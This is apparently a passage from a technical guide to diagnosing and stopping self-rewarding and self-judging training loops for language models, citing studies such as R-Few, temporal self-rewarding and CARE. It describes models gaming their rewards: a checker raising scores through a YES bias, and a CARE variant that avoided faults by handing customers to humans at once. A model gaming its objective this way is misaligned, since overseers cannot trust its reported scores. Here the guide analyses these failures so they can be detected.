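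In an experiment with 2,000 examples, REUSE accepted about three changes per run, and none was false when checked against a separate set of 50,000. Always accepting the best-scoring candidate led to 13 changes per run, of which 19% were false. REUSE made the decisions more trustworthy, but the final systems were almost equally good, with improvements of 7.02 and 7.04 points. For checkpoints, REUSE would need a separate test to detect a decline, because it tests only for gains.

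The simplest protection is a sealed set of test items that plays no part in choosing a checkpoint or a setting. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 such items, which removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the gain's typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still about as large as a typical gain, and they estimate that measuring gains of a few points takes a few hundred items. Each sealed set can support only one decision. If the experimenter changes the loop after a disappointing result and tests the new model on the same items, those items have become part of the selection, and the next final test needs new ones.

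## What to do once the loop is stopped

The latest weights are usually not the ones to keep when training ends, and whether another run is worthwhile depends on why the last one went wrong. The work goes in this order:

1. Restore the chosen checkpoint in every role the model plays. If the judge and the checker share weights, both go back together.
2. Run the sealed test once, comparing the restored model with the model from before the loop on the same items.
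3. Find out which part of the loop failed, using measurements from before and after the peak.
4. Finish with the restored model, restart the loop under changed conditions, or bring in outside information.

Restoring the weights leaves the outputs of later checkpoints in place. If the step-200 judge labelled 10,000 answer pairs for training another model, those labels need replacing too.

The sealed test can end the process. If the restored model is no better than the original, the original is the one to use. Testing the second-best checkpoint instead would require a new sealed set. If the restored judge passes and nobody plans another run, it can start labelling data before the diagnosis is done.

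### Finding the part that failed

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy is steady, but the checker's fidelity and rank agreement fall | The checker has become lenient or can't tell evaluations apart | Restart with a new scoring format or a separate checker |
| Judge accuracy is steady, but fewer of the flaws it names are real | The reward depends on verdicts and ignores reasons | Add a check of the reasons to the reward, using human scores for a sample |
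| Accuracy and critique checks fall together | Training has damaged the model, or the test material has become harder | Give the chosen checkpoint the same material; if it does well, train for fewer steps or more slowly |
| Accuracy is steady on old answers but falls on current ones | The judge can't recognise the mistakes that remain | Label current answers, and use known answers, unit tests or commit-first judging in the reward |
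| Order reversals rise | Position bias is growing, or the answers have become too similar | Compare pairs in both orders and drop conflicting verdicts from training |
| The judge accepts more of a fixed batch of old answers | The judge is becoming lenient | Check a labelled sample, and give the judge and checker different output formats |
| Most scores in a group are equal, or paired answers are nearly alike | There is too little contrast to learn from | Use harder prompts, or take rejected answers from an older model |
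| The held-out score rises but the sealed test doesn't improve | The held-out set has worn out | Build a new one before the next run |
| The chosen checkpoint scores differently when measured again | The prompt, software or labels have changed, or the verdicts are noisy | Repeat the measurement, and fix any change before blaming the model |

Several symptoms have more than one possible cause, and replacing one part at a time helps to separate the causes. For example, if the checker's rank agreement has fallen, the experimenter can have the chosen checkpoint and the last checkpoint each score both sets of held-out evaluations. Here are some invented results.

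| Checker | Evaluations by the chosen checkpoint | Evaluations by the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen checkpoint | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Last checkpoint | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Changing the checker lowers agreement by 0.30, while changing the evaluations lowers it by only 0.05, so the checker has got worse. If changing the evaluations had caused the large drop instead, the evaluations would have become harder to score, and bringing back the old checker wouldn't help much. This test needs no new labelling if gold labels are attached to the rules, as in SV-HARD.

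### What a restart can change

If the loop restarts from the chosen checkpoint with the same prompts, reward and settings, the best forecast is that it will go the way the previous run did. In the main run by Liu and colleagues, a restart from step 130 would use a new random seed and might delay the decline, but the reward would still favour the same mistakes. Lin's chains of short training campaigns on programming tasks support this, since accuracy kept peaking and falling within campaigns. Repeating the run from the original weights is useful mainly for checking whether the peak comes at the same point.

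A simple equation from Liu and colleagues shows what has to change. They write the checker's score as

$$S = aU + bB + \varepsilon$$

where $U$ is the true quality of the judge's reasoning, $B$ is a surface bias such as a tendency to write YES, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Training can raise $S$ by improving the reasoning or by increasing the bias. A restart with the same format leaves $a$ and $b$ roughly as they were. They replaced YES-or-NO checking with a single score to reduce $b$, which let the judge improve for a while.

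New prompts help only if the model's attempts at them differ in quality. Liu and colleagues point out that, for a judge, this depends on both the rule and the answer. If an answer plainly satisfies a rule, nearly every evaluation will be right and the model will have almost nothing to learn. New prompts also can't correct a false belief that the judge applies to all of them, which takes new labels or other outside evidence.

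#### Taking the two answers from different times

Loops that train on answer pairs can run out of contrast. In a standard self-rewarding loop with Llama 3.1 8B, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that the preferred and rejected answers became more alike. The gap between their scores, as measured by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to about a ninth of its original size. The DPO update depends on the difference between the gradients for the two answers, and the paper proves that

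$$\|\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\| \le C\,\|h_w - h_l\|$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the model's internal representations of the preferred and rejected answers, and $C$ is a constant for that pair. As the representations converge, the update shrinks towards zero.

The remedy is to take the answers from different versions of the model. For each prompt, one round works as follows:

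1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers, and the current model scores all fourteen.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the preferred one. The lowest-scoring of the fourteen becomes the rejected one, so it often comes from the initial model.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers.
4. If the current model scores one of the new answers above the preferred one, the new answer replaces it. The current model then trains on the improved pairs.

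Two rounds of this method take about as much computing as four ordinary rounds. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method reached a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark that uses a language model as judge, it scored 34.4 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 21.5 for ordinary self-rewarding.

These large gains came from a change that adds no outside information during the loop, so a better-designed loop can sometimes do much more with the same judge. But the method addresses a loop that has stalled. If the judge prefers wrong answers, widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers only strengthens the training signal in the wrong direction. The initial model is also a good source of rejected answers only while it is worse than the current model, which may no longer be true after a decline.

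### How much outside information is enough

The most direct evidence comes from Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*. They started from R-Zero, a loop without human data, in which a "challenger" model writes questions and a "solver" answers them. The solver's reward is for matching its own majority answer. The challenger's reward is highest when the solver's estimated success rate $\hat{p}$ is one half:

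$$R = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| - \text{a penalty for repetition}$$

Their version, R-Few, adds a small sample of human-labelled questions in two places. The challenger gets zero to five of them as examples each time it writes a question. The solver trains on both the human-labelled and the synthetic questions, keeping only those it gets right 30% to 70% of the time. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning.

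| Training | Human-labelled questions | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the dataset | about 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the dataset | about 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, full dataset | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Much of R-Few's gain came from the loop without human data. That loop supplied 6.3 of the 8.8 points that the 4-billion-parameter model gained with 5% of the human data, and 3.8 of the 6.8 points that the 8-billion-parameter model gained. Increasing the human data from 1% to 5% added 0.8 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one.

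The larger R-Few model leads the one trained on the full dataset only because of AMC, a benchmark of competition problems. Without AMC, R-Few averages 54.8 and the model trained on the full dataset averages 54.9. The comparison also doesn't include a model trained only on the 5% sample, so some of R-Few's gain may come from ordinary supervised learning rather than better guidance for the loop.

The human questions seemed to keep the loop steadier. In R-Zero, a measure of variety in the challenger's wording fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It later recovered, but only because the questions became much longer, which adds word combinations without making them more varied. With R-Few, both variety and length stayed stable. The solver trained for only 100 steps, so we don't know whether a few thousand labels would prevent a later decline.

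#### Other kinds of anchor

Outside information can also come from unlabelled documents. In SPICE, another loop that Yu and colleagues include in their comparison, the challenger writes questions from documents and takes the correct answers from the text. With SPICE, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 51.4, slightly above R-Few with 5% of the data, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.4. These figures come from SPICE's own report, so small differences mean little. But they suggest that a large collection of unlabelled documents can help as much as thousands of labelled questions, at least when the documents contain checkable answers.

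An external filter can be enough even if it never supplies an answer. Pu and colleagues, for example, used a Python interpreter to screen out programs without a stable output. Their loop could tolerate a few bad programs, but how many can get through without doing harm probably depends on the task.

For open-ended writing, which can't be checked against documents or by a program, one approach is to train the judge on checkable tasks too. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, acts as its own critic on open-ended tasks. Its developers kept updating the critic on tasks with verifiable answers, expecting the better judgement to carry over. This is plausible for skills such as following an argument or spotting a false claim. It is less clear why accuracy in arithmetic should make a model better at judging essays, so a held-out set of essays is still necessary.

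Keeping real data in the training mix is another option, though the calculation by Zenil and colleagues doesn't give the number of labels a language model would need. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment called the Mirror Loop, in which models from three providers revised their own text for ten rounds with no outside feedback. The amount of new information per revision fell by 55%, but it rose again when a single verification step was added in the third round. The experiment didn't change any model's weights, so it shows only that a small amount of outside checking can have a large effect.

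None of this gives a general rule. Chen and colleagues conclude that loops with no outside signal degrade, but that practical systems need not run without one. They leave open how little grounding is enough, writing that "no one has established the exchange rate".

### A deployed loop with an external diagnosis

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a loop in commercial use at Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by Meituan. Their aim was to replace GPT-5.4, which was handling customer-service conversations in seven regions, with a 31-billion-parameter model of their own. The new model first learned from past conversations. After that, each update went through these steps:

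1. The model handles part of the live traffic. An external frontier model looks for faulty conversations, without seeing which system produced them or any earlier quality labels. A separate review has to confirm each fault.
2. The external model assigns a cause. Where possible, it replays the case with only the model, the instructions or the tools changed. Only faults in the model's own decisions lead to training, while people repair faulty instructions and broken tools.
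3. The system cuts the conversation off at the model's first wrong decision. An external model proposes the smallest correction that was justified by what the model knew at that moment, and an independent verifier accepts or rejects it.
4. A frozen copy of the model reads the diagnosis and the correction. The model in training doesn't see them, but learns to match the copy's word probabilities on a response of its own.
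5. The new version must score at least as high as the deployed one on 559 simulated conversations. It then has to do well in a live comparison with GPT-5.4, and a person has to approve it. The previous version stays available as a fallback.

The combined score in the last step is the average of two numbers, the share of simulated cases the model completes correctly and the share of conversations without a confirmed fault.

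| Version | Simulated cases passed | Conversations with a confirmed fault | Combined score | User satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 93.0% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.6 points |
| Update 1 | 93.1% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.0 |
| Update 2 | 94.6% | 4.72% | 94.93 | −4.9 |
| Update 3 | 95.3% | 4.47% | 95.42 | −3.1 |
| Update 4 | 95.2% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.3 |
| Update 5 | 94.1% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.7 |
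| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 4.60% | 96.10 | |

The overall improvement is substantial, but the evidence for individual updates is weaker. The combined score has a margin of error of a little over 1 point on 559 cases, and several updates raised it by about half a point or less. Comparing versions on the same cases reduces the error, but Jiang and colleagues give no error margins for these comparisons. The last update was also the best of four configurations tested on those 559 cases, so its score is probably a little too high. Two of the four scored below update 4 and would have failed the test. The satisfaction leads in the last two periods could be due to chance. Engineers also changed the surrounding software between versions.

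The experiment also shows that even a little outside information can harm a model that trains on it in the wrong way. The last update used 280 corrections. When Jiang and colleagues trained the model to imitate the corrected text, it began calling tools without stopping. When they used DPO to train it to prefer each correction over the original mistake, it learned to hand customers to a human in the first turn. It then passed only 15.1% of simulated cases, although its fault rate of 1.88% was slightly lower than that of the version they deployed. A model that avoids decisions makes few faulty ones, so choosing by fault rate alone would have led them to deploy the wrong model.

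Unlike a self-judging loop, CARE never has the model judge its own conversations. Jiang and colleagues argue that a model diagnosing its own failures would reinforce its errors. Zhou's results make that plausible, but Jiang's group didn't run a version in which the model diagnosed itself, so we can't tell how much the external model contributed. They also haven't yet checked the fault rate against human annotations in the languages the service uses.

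### What the anchors cost

If each label takes a person three minutes, the 250 or so verdicts in SV-HARD would take about 12 hours. The smaller R-Few sample would take about 115 hours, the larger one 580, and the full dataset more than 11,000. Labelling a held-out set for stopping therefore takes much less time than labelling training data, and leaving it out is hard to justify in any run that uses a lot of computing.

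An external model saves human time, but it costs money to run, and the loop still depends on an outside developer's model for its diagnoses. Jiang and colleagues report that replacing GPT-5.4 completely would cut the serving cost per order by 70.5%. They count the cost of GPT-5.4's remaining traffic, the processors that run the new model, and a fixed machine cost. They don't appear to count the external model's round-the-clock inspections, which a full accounting would have to include.

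The claim that loops can do without anchors is partly right. R-Zero improved both models without human questions, and Liu and colleagues improved a judge without gold labels in its reward. But both studies needed labelled tests to show that the gains were real, and Liu and colleagues also needed labels to choose the checkpoint. Even a loop that corrects itself may depend on outside evidence. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran four rounds of training on a 30-billion-parameter model without human intervention. Midway through, its internal score reached record highs while its performance on an external target didn't improve. The system detected the mismatch and began to treat further gains in the internal score as a bad sign, which it could do only because it had the external target for comparison.

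An experimenter who plans many runs can measure how much labelled examples help a particular loop. The method is to restart from the same checkpoint with different numbers of labelled examples in the reward, such as 0, 250, 1,000 and 4,000, and compare how high and how late the held-out score peaks. Each number needs at least two or three runs, because a single peak may be luck. For a one-off project, this would take more work than it saves, and a small labelling budget is better spent on the failure that the diagnosis identified, such as current answers that the judge wrongly accepts.
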